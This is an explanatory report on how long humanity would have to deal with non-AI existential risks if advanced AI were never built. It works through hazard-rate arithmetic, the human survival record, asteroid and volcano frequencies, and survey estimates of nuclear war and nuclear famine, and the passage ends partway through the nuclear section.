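# How Long Humanity Has to Deal with Existential Risks if Advanced AI Is Never Built

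## The question, and how a risk is turned into a number of years

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some, such as a large asteroid impact, have existed as long as humans have. Others are recent and human-made, such as nuclear war or a virus engineered to spread and kill. Much of the current debate is about a newer risk, advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

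If nobody ever built advanced AI, humanity would still face other existential dangers, which together make up the background risk. Humanity would have some time to make this risk small before one of those dangers struck, and published estimates of that time range from decades to hundreds of thousands of years. Part of the gap reflects real disagreement about the dangers, but a surprising amount comes from the arithmetic used to turn a risk into a number of years.

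### Why anyone asks

Several current proposals would ban advanced AI or delay it for a long time. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially every intellectual task. The ban would be permanent, and other advanced AI would be paused until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the senator's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The mildest proposal comes from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who want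 development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios's *First look* (2026).

Proposals to delay advanced AI assume that there is time to spare, but rarely argue for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty that would hold for "potentially decades". The drawbacks it lists are lost benefits from AI, some added risk of authoritarian rule, loss of the American lead in the field, leaks of sensitive information, and losses to industry. It does not list the chance of a nuclear war or a pandemic during the wait. That chance may be small enough to leave out, but this depends on how many years humanity has to deal with such risks if advanced AI is never built, which is the subject of this report.

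In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that waiting is safe and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Responding to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", a line highlighted by the newsletter Import AI (2026). He mostly means that people now alive will die of age and illness unless some technology prevents it, which would be true even if the species were in no danger. His point therefore bears much less on how long humanity as a whole can last than on whether a delay is worth the lives lost during it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay of March 2026, acknowledges those losses and still favours restraint.

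### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The definition at the top is close to that of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about these risks. *What is existential security?*, a forum post about the book, quotes his definition as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's much earlier paper *Existential Risks* used nearly the same terms. Economists prefer a definition they can use in an equation, so *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) counts a catastrophe as existential if it kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero.

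Extinction is the plainest example of an existential catastrophe, but it would be hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Humanity's ability to notice the threat and respond would also have to fail.

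Civilisational collapse, the loss of the institutions and industry that keep large societies running, is existential only if nobody ever rebuilds. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described such a case, in which a catastrophe wrecks civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that people live as foragers from then on. He also counts permanent totalitarian rule over everyone as existential, although nobody need die for that to happen. A collapse that lasted three centuries and then ended would be among the worst things in history but would not meet the definition. Since no worldwide industrial collapse has ever happened, any estimate of the odds of recovery is partly a guess.

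A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity but need not end it. There is no agreed threshold, but ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10 per cent of the world's population, which today is more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

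These distinctions greatly change the number of years. If a global catastrophe is ten times as likely as an existential one, the expected wait for it is a tenth as long. Someone who warns that humanity has only decades left and someone who estimates tens of thousands of years may be talking about different events.

### Three readings of "no advanced AI"

The other half of the question is just as loose. "If advanced AI were never built" can describe at least three worlds.

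In the *simple-tools world*, AI never advances far. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as H.F. asked readers to imagine more than 10,000 years without artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities), in which AI has little social or economic effect and people still live and die within about a century. H.F. asked why humanity could not simply accept that condition. By 15 January 2024, after readers had replied, H.F. no longer thought it realistic to stall technology permanently and had begun to doubt even a long pause.

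Capable AI now exists, so the simple-tools world is a pure counterfactual that no policy could bring about. On 3 September 2026, the day of the Sanders announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The counterfactual is still useful because it isolates the other dangers from anything AI does to them. It is also, by default, the world that older estimates describe. As late as August 2022, McAleese wrote in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that systems such as GPT-3 were too narrow and too limited in understanding to be a significant existential risk. An estimate of pandemic risk from those years had little capable AI to take into account.

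In the *frozen world*, AI stays at its level of late 2026 and people keep using it. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted comes close to this. It would forbid training any new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue. It is hard to design a treaty that would freeze AI exactly at today's level, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. A model trained at the limit will therefore be more capable by the time any treaty takes effect than a model trained with the same amount of computation is now.

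The Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, might freeze AI capabilities at a slightly lower level. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and it provides for the supervised destruction of such systems. If Brockman's description of Astra is right, the definition could cover a model that has already been released.

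A frozen world keeps whatever effects today's AI has on the other dangers. Scher and colleagues list its misuse for large cyberattacks and new biological weapons. But their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects narrow AI, built for particular tasks, to keep helping with biological and medical problems, according to the *Summary* of its case for a moratorium. The background risk in the frozen world could therefore be higher or lower than in the simple-tools world, and an estimate made for one needs some adjustment before it applies to the other.

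Most of the actual proposals amount to a *long ban*, in which nobody builds advanced AI for some decades, or perhaps centuries, and then somebody does. This raises a narrower question than how long humanity would last: how much background risk builds up between now and the end of the ban.

### From a rate to a number of years

The central quantity is the hazard rate, written h: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is that number multiplied by itself t times. For small h this is almost exactly e^(−ht). If the rate changes from year to year, one adds up the yearly rates first. In general, the chance S(t) that humanity survives to time t is

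S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

where the integral is simply the running total of the hazard. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* starts from the same quantity, the chance of surviving to a given date if nobody attempts superintelligence.

Two lengths of time come out of this formula when h is constant. The median survival time is the number of years after which the accumulated chance of catastrophe reaches one half. Setting S(t) to 0.5 gives

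median = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

The other length needs a choice. A risk budget, p, is the total chance of catastrophe that one is willing to run up while waiting. Setting S(t) to 1 − p gives

years until the budget runs out = −ln(1 − p) / h

If the risk is 1 per cent a century, the yearly hazard is −ln(0.99)/100, or about 0.0001005. The median time is 0.693 divided by that hazard, or about 6,900 years. With a budget of 1 per cent total risk, the time is 100 years, because the assumed risk is 1 per cent a century.

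| Background risk | Median survival time | Years to use up a 1 per cent budget | Years to use up a 10 per cent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 603,000 | 8,700 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 a century | 69,000 | 1,000 | 10,500 |
| 1 per cent a century | 6,900 | 100 | 1,050 |
| 10 per cent a century | 660 | 9.5 | 100 |

The top row comes from a 2019 estimate, reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh, in which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. This is an upper limit on natural risk alone, so the row shows roughly the least time humanity would have without any human-made dangers, assuming the record of scattered early humans is a fair guide to a fragile modern civilisation. The other rows use round numbers. One per cent a century is the rate in a worked example of Ord's, not his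 estimate of the actual risk.

In each column, the time shrinks in proportion as the risk grows. In every row, the median is 69 times as long as the time that a 1 per cent budget allows. Two people can therefore agree completely about asteroids, wars and viruses, while one reports that humanity has 6,900 years and the other reports a century. They disagree only about how much risk is tolerable, which further research on the hazards cannot settle.

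Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI unacceptable. Anyone who agrees should presumably also keep the total risk from waiting below 10 per cent. At 1 per cent a century, it would reach that level in about 1,050 years. A stricter budget of 1 per cent would last only nine and a half years if the risk were 10 per cent a century. The 20 years of *A Narrow Path* would add about 2.1 per cent at that rate, or 0.2 per cent at 1 per cent a century. Ord is stricter still, since he wants one budget for humanity's entire future. It cannot be refilled, so a century of waiting leaves less for every later generation.

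At a constant risk of 1 per cent a century, the catastrophe is as likely in the next century as in any later century that humanity reaches, so the median of 6,900 years is not a deadline. There is a one-in-four chance that the catastrophe comes within the first 2,900 years, and a one-in-four chance that humanity is still there after 13,800. If humanity survives a thousand years at that rate, the median time remaining is still 6,900 years. The average is longer than the median because a few very long survivals pull it up. Ord puts it at 100 more centuries.

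Everything so far assumes a fixed rate. If the hazard falls quickly enough, there may be no median. In Ord's example, the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and drops by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on. The cumulative hazard levels off near 0.1, so the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.5 per cent. *What is existential security?* adds that a fixed rate can also keep the total risk low for a very long time if it is tiny, since a rate of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

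Uncertainty about the rate also affects the number of years. Suppose someone gives even odds to a risk of 10 per cent a century and a risk of 1 in 1,000 a century. On a 1 per cent budget, the first allows 9.5 years and the second about 1,000. Together they allow about 19 years, far fewer than the 500 or so midway between the two figures, because the chance of catastrophe in the near term is the average of the two chances, and the higher one supplies nearly all of it. A pessimistic estimate therefore affects the answer far more than an equally credible optimistic one, at least for anyone with a small budget.

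### Dangers that come once

The formula works only for risks that accumulate over time. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* both distinguish these state risks from transition risks, which Bostrom calls step risks. A state risk accumulates with each year that humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. McAleese gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples. A transition risk comes once, when humanity passes through a change such as the arrival of a new technology. Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

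*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical paper on the pacing of AI, makes the difference between state and step risk exact by keeping two running totals. State hazard adds up over time. Step hazard adds up over capability, so a given advance adds the same step risk however long it takes. A pause of length δ, with no safety work during it, adds δ times the current state hazard to the first total and nothing to the second. Years are therefore the natural unit for state risk. A 2 per cent transition risk from a technology can't be expressed in years without specifying when, if ever, the technology will arrive.

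The distinction matters even without advanced AI, because other inventions could bring transition risks of their own. McAleese names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. In a world with a steady state risk of 1 in 1,000 a century, a 1 per cent risk budget lasts 1,000 years. If an invention arrives in year 60 with a 2 per cent chance of immediately causing an existential catastrophe, the budget runs out that year, but the median falls only from 69,000 years to about 67,000.

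The two kinds of risk can be hard to separate in practice. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single change, but it created a lasting danger that rises and falls with international politics. Forecasts of the form "x per cent this century" commonly combine both kinds, and anyone who extends such a figure at the same rate into later centuries is assuming that equally dangerous inventions will keep arriving for ever.

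Fitch suggested to Ord that state risks should be met quickly and transition risks carefully. These aims conflict for advanced AI, because delaying it allows more care but prolongs exposure to other risks. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how large the state risk is. Bostrom judged it low compared with the transition risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on his book. As a counterargument, the notes cite the Great Filter, the idea that something prevents nearly all life from reaching the stars and may still lie ahead of us. This is indirect evidence at best. For natural state risks, the record of survival is long enough to base an estimate on.

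## Natural hazards: asteroids, volcanoes and the long record of survival

Humanity has survived every asteroid impact and volcanic eruption so far, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards. This method covers even hazards that nobody has thought of, which could be missed by listing each hazard and adding up the odds.

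### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Suppose that natural causes wipe out the species with the same probability m every year. The chance of lasting that long is then (1 − m)^200,000, or about e^(−200,000m). If m were 1 in 10,000, the exponent would be −20 and the chance of such a record about 1 in 485 million. Either our ancestors were absurdly lucky or the true rate is lower. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of the record is still slightly below one in a million. It reaches one in ten at a rate of about 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the true rate is below the first of these figures and modestly confident that it is below the second. Older starting points give lower ceilings:

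| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives the record a one-in-ten chance | Yearly rate that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

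Even the highest of these upper bounds leaves a good deal of time. If the extinction risk is 1 in 14,000 a year, the median survival time is about 10,000 years, and the cumulative risk takes about 140 years to reach 1 per cent. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the median is about 60,000 years, and the cumulative risk takes about 870 years to reach 1 per cent.

The estimate in the bottom row, 1 in 870,000, is the least reliable. *Homo* once included several species, so the genus could survive the loss of some of them. Only one species is left, and its extinction would end the genus.

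### The survivorship objection

Anyone who looks back will find a record of survival, however dangerous the world has been, because nobody would be here to look if the species had died out. If a species also needs 200,000 years to develop science, then every scientist will look back on at least 200,000 years without extinction, and nothing about the level of risk can be inferred from that record.

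Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by adding a step they call observerhood, the point at which a species can study its own past. They then calculate the probability of a 200,000-year record, given that the species reached observerhood before dying out. In their simplest model, observerhood arises by chance at a constant yearly rate. If it tends to arise quickly, the correction disappears. If it is extremely slow to arise, the likelihood of the record rises from e^(−mt) to (1 + mt)e^(−mt), where t is the length of the record. This is the largest increase possible in the model, and it raises the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000 and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

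The correction is small because, in a very dangerous world, only species that develop science early survive to do so. If the extinction risk were 1 in 1,000 a year and developing science normally took a million years, the few species that succeeded would do so after about 1,000 years on average, since nearly all the slower ones would have died. Their scientists would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore evidence of a fairly safe world, even for people who had to survive to see it.

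Two further models, in which the step becomes more likely over time or requires several stages in sequence, behave the same way unless their parameters are extreme. The objection fully holds only if observers take a fixed time of close to 200,000 years to emerge and cannot emerge early, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, yet modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing was evidently not fixed. This is decent evidence, but being able to paint is far short of being able to date fossils, and nobody knows how early science could have developed.

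Evidence from other species largely avoids the problem, because their extinction would not have stopped anyone from studying them. The highest fossil estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 556,000 a year for any one species. That is well below 1 in 87,000 but above 1 in 870,000, which is another reason not to rely on the *Homo* figure. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk was constant, those lifespans imply yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the natural rate may have been lower. By a generous count, there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

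### How often the known hazards strike

The bound would be in doubt if a hazard able to kill everyone struck more often than the bound allows. The intervals below come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and, for most of the eruptions, from the volcanologists Cassidy and Mani. Each step on the eruption scale is a tenfold increase in erupted material. Tambora in 1815 was a 7, and Toba, 74,000 years ago, was a 9.

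| Event | Average interval in years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of magnitude 7 | 625 to 1,200 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 12 |
| Eruption of magnitude 8 | 15,000 to 17,000 | 1 in 150 to 1 in 170 |
| Eruption of magnitude 9 | 60,000 to 6 million | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt (lava covering a whole region) | 20 to 32 million | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 320,000 |
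| Dangerous supernova (exploding star) | 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst (intense flash of radiation from space) | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

Volcanic eruptions of magnitude 7 and 8 happen more often than once every 87,000 years, and our species has survived many of them. Events that could plausibly kill everyone are much rarer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set the threshold for a dangerous asteroid at about 5 kilometres, and they associate mass extinctions with flood basalts rather than explosive eruptions. Nobody can do anything about an exploding star, but the risk from one per century is so small that it hardly affects the total risk.

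The volcanic figures are the least settled. An older catalogue gave an interval of 1.1 million years between eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, while a newer one gives 17,000 years. Because the estimate changed so much, it is useful to have a bound on the risk that does not depend on catalogues.

### What surveys and deflection have changed

People have made more progress in dealing with large asteroids than with any other natural hazard. When the US Congress ordered NASA in 1998 to search for those wider than a kilometre, astronomers knew of about 200, roughly 20 per cent of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). By August 2025 they had found 874, and an estimated 50 remained to be found, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) gives a slightly more cautious estimate, that 90 to 95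 per cent have been found. None of the large asteroids discovered by 2022 posed any impact risk for at least a century, according to European Space Agency figures reported in The Watchers' *Milestone* (2022).

This greatly reduces the risk in the table. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids and none of those will hit, the chance of such an impact in the next century falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Most people would probably survive such an impact, and researchers disagree about whether it would count as a global catastrophe. But the lower estimate holds only as far ahead as astronomers can project the orbits, so over tens of thousands of years safety depends on somebody repeating the surveys and being able to push an asteroid aside.

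NASA tested such a push on 26 September 2022, when it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre moonlet of the asteroid Didymos. The crash shortened the moonlet's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the change in speed as 2.6 millimetres per second. That alone would move an asteroid about 80 kilometres in a year, and the change in its orbit would add to the drift. Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across, so a mission like DART would need years or decades of warning.

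In November 2026 the European probe Hera found that DART's crater spans the full width of Dimorphos, that the moonlet is tumbling chaotically, and that hundreds of boulders are circling it and the asteroid it orbits (IT-Online, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). Hera still has to measure the moonlet's mass, which scientists need to judge how effective the impact was and to predict how a similar impact would affect another asteroid (Business Today, *NASA’s asteroid crash test left a crater*). A 5-kilometre asteroid of the same density would have about 36,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so DART is weak evidence that anyone could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten the species. Space officials said in February 2026 that there was currently no way to deflect even the smaller asteroids that could destroy a city (The Washington Times, 2026).

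Most of the current effort goes into those smaller asteroids. To estimate how often one of 140 metres or more hits Earth, Nugent and colleagues simulated the paths of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit. Scaled to the real population of about 22,800, that gives one impact every 11,000 years, compared with one every 25,000 in other recent work. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three hits. The two rates imply that humans have lived through roughly 8 to 18 such impacts in the past 200,000 years.

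Astronomers have found fewer than half of these asteroids. At the current pace, they would need another 30 years to reach the 90 per cent that Congress asked for, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should speed this up because it can detect dark asteroids that ground telescopes tend to miss. NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 and expects it to find at least two-thirds of the missing asteroids in five years. The warning system had its first real test when 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, briefly had a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and the United Nations formally notified its member states. By 24 February 2025, further observations had cut the chance to 0.004 per cent, according to Kofler's *Near Earth Asteroids*. This work should save lives,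 perhaps a great many, but it adds very little to the number of years before an existential catastrophe.

Volcanoes have no equivalent of DART. Cassidy and Mani put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more this century at about 1 in 6. Much of the cooling after an eruption comes from sulphur, and a smaller eruption can release as much sulphur as a giant one. Toba ejected more than 100 times as much material as the 1257 eruption of Rinjani, in Indonesia, but probably a broadly similar amount of sulphur. Rinjani cooled the world by about 2.5 degrees, and Cassidy and Mani think the same eruption might now cool it by about 4, because climate change has altered how air and sea circulate. In a model they cite, cooling of only 1.8 degrees reduced world crop production by 11 per cent.

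An eruption like that could cause a global famine, but Cassidy and Mani consider it highly unlikely that an explosive eruption would directly cause human extinction. They offer no replacement for Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 existential risk from volcanoes this century. Preparation would mostly mean feeding people through several bad harvests. Mani complained to SciTechDaily that asteroid threats receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year while volcano preparedness is severely underfunded. This funding gap is hard to defend given the two hazards' chances per century.

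### Natural hazards in a crowded, connected world

Any inference from the long record assumes that the risk has not risen. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) accepts this for the hazards themselves, since it would be an odd coincidence if asteroids became more frequent just as people built cities. But hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or imported grain, so their survival is poor evidence about a society that does. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede some of this. For instance, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

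Baum is right about the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, so the one-in-ten test rules out only risks above 1 in 4,300 a year, or about 2.3 per cent a century. The modern global economy is a couple of centuries old at most, so the test rules out almost nothing for it. As Cassidy and Mani point out, no eruption of magnitude 8 has occurred since civilisation began. How much the risk of collapse adds to existential risk depends on whether survivors would rebuild, and Baum is less optimistic about that than Bostrom and Ord are.

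For extinction itself, modern conditions matter most in the case of disease. An infection that once burned out in a single valley can now reach every continent within days, and Baum cites David Manheim's argument that researchers have underestimated natural pandemics for reasons like this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the old rate of extinction was at most 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 870,000. Someone who thinks natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to believe that modern life has multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

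A 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction from disease looks far too high. The number of people has grown roughly a thousandfold since before farming, so the number of new human infections could plausibly have risen as much. It would be surprising if the chance of extinction had too, because a disease would have to reach practically everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or disable nearly all of them. People also now understand infection and can make vaccines.

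A smaller increase is harder to dismiss. If disease made up the whole of the annual 1 in 87,000 ceiling and modern life had made it ten times as dangerous, the risk would be about 1.1 per cent a century, enough to use up a 1 per cent budget in under 90 years. Nothing suggests that the risk is that high, but the survival record is not enough to exclude it. The extra danger could be classed as human-made, which would keep the natural total low, and Baum thinks there is a case for dropping the distinction between natural and human-made risks altogether. Either way, the added risk counts in full when estimating how many years humanity has.

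### Gott's argument from elapsed time

In 1993, the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a bolder use of the same record. If someone observes a thing at a moment that is not special, the fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that its future will last at least Y times as long as its past is therefore 1/(1 + Y). With 95 per cent confidence, its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, with a median of 200,000.

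*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) distinguishes Gott's argument from the philosopher John Leslie's doomsday argument, which starts from rival theories of how long humanity will last and shifts belief towards those that predict an earlier end. The paper also describes a variant of Gott's argument that counts births instead of years. By common estimates, somewhat more than 100 billion people have been born, and about 130 million more are born each year. At that rate, the median estimate of humanity's remaining time falls from 200,000 years to less than a thousand. The argument is not much use for planning, because its answer changes more than two-hundredfold depending on whether it counts years or births.

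The physicist Carlton Caves made a more basic objection in two papers titled *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the second published in 2008. He argued that Gott's rule holds only for an observer who knows that something is under way but not how old it is, and who therefore can't make a forecast in years. Once the observer learns the age, the forecast must also take into account what else is known about how long such things last, and Gott's rule no longer follows. For example, knowledge of human lifespans rules out giving a 90-year-old woman even odds of living another 90 years.

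Caves's objection seems to rule out treating Gott's interval as a forecast. The interval also doesn't account for recent changes such as nuclear weapons and asteroid surveys. Its lower limit of 5,100 years corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a century, or 1 in 200,000 a year, which is below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. The two figures don't independently support each other, because both are based on the same 200,000 years of human survival.

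### The limit set by the Sun

Baum estimates that, even without a catastrophe, Earth will become uninhabitable in roughly one billion years as the Sun grows too warm, but notes that people could delay this by blocking some of the sunlight or conceivably by moving the planet outwards. Hardly any estimate of humanity's remaining time comes near this limit. For a 50% chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the total risk from all sources down to about 1 in 1.4 billion a year.

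## Nuclear war and climate change

Humans have lived with asteroids for 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only 81, so our survival so far puts no useful limit on the danger from nuclear war. The usual alternative is to estimate the chance of each step towards an existential catastrophe: that a war begins in a given year, that it becomes large, that smoke from burning cities causes severe cooling and famine, and that the survivors never recover. Multiplying these chances gives a yearly existential risk. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that nuclear war is a state risk, meaning that its cumulative chance grows for as long as the weapons exist. A similar method can be used for climate change, though it doesn't fit as well.

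### The chance of war in a given year

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Under the one-in-ten test from the previous section, this 81-year record rules out only rates above about 2.8 per cent a year. It barely helps in choosing between rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which would produce such a record 44 per cent and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. Survivorship is a smaller problem here, since most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them.

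Near misses give some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but nobody knows how close each one came to causing it. In October 1962, by most accounts, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In September 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. If there have been ten such incidents, and each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in war, the average risk since 1945 was about 1.2 per cent a year. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the average was 0.12 per cent. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. At one in three, that crisis alone adds 0.4 percentage points to the average annual risk since 1945.

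Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, complains that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Surveys of experts still rely on intuition, but they narrow the range. In the largest survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The typical participant spent nine hours on the task. The table compares their answers with those from two earlier surveys cited in the paper.

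| Event | Who answered | Median chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 11 experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| A nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| The same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | about 0.05% |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions, since a single bomb would count in the first two rows but probably not in the others. A 2022 forecasting tournament used a stricter threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, and the experts' median came to about 0.11 per cent a year. But definitions don't explain the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey, because both groups answered the same question. Most participants in that survey lived in the United States or Western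 Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely battlefields are.

The annual risk also depends on events. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and an invasion would roughly double the risk. A figure such as 1 per cent a year is therefore an average over calm years and a few very dangerous ones.

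### How large the war becomes

The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues spread the risk of nuclear war fairly evenly over five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas. Only the first two are between powers with very large arsenals. If each rivalry accounts for about a fifth of the risk, a nuclear war has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of involving those powers, and even they might stop after a few detonations.

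Estimates of nuclear escalation are unusually easy to distort. Peter and Josh, two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a forecaster who starts by treating all possible outcomes of a nuclear strike in Ukraine as equally likely. The forecaster can make a large war look very improbable, without learning anything about war, by listing many separate outcomes in which the conflict is contained, such as to one battlefield, to one region, to Ukraine, or to Ukraine and its neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters and subject experts about both first use and later escalation, partly because their level of disagreement gives some idea of how uncertain the forecasts are.

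As a rough check, dividing the 0.25 per cent for a nuclear war that kills 10 million by the 0.68 per cent for any use of nuclear weapons in combat gives a little over one in three. The two surveys are 27 years apart and had different participants, so this supports only a rough range, somewhere between a tenth and a half.

### Soot, cooling and famine

A large nuclear war could kill far more people by hunger than by blast. Explosions over cities start fires, and very intense fires can carry soot into the stratosphere. There it can block sunlight for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress. Lower in the atmosphere, rain and settling would clear the soot fairly quickly.

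Research teams disagree about how bad the consequences of a nuclear war would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. He contrasts this with Reisner and colleagues (2019), who expect less soot and milder consequences.

Xia's team used a climate model to calculate how an assumed amount of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They put those changes into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed once its stored food ran out. They assumed countries would stop exporting food. In the cases below, people eat half of the human-edible grain that is now fed to animals.

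| Weapons on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

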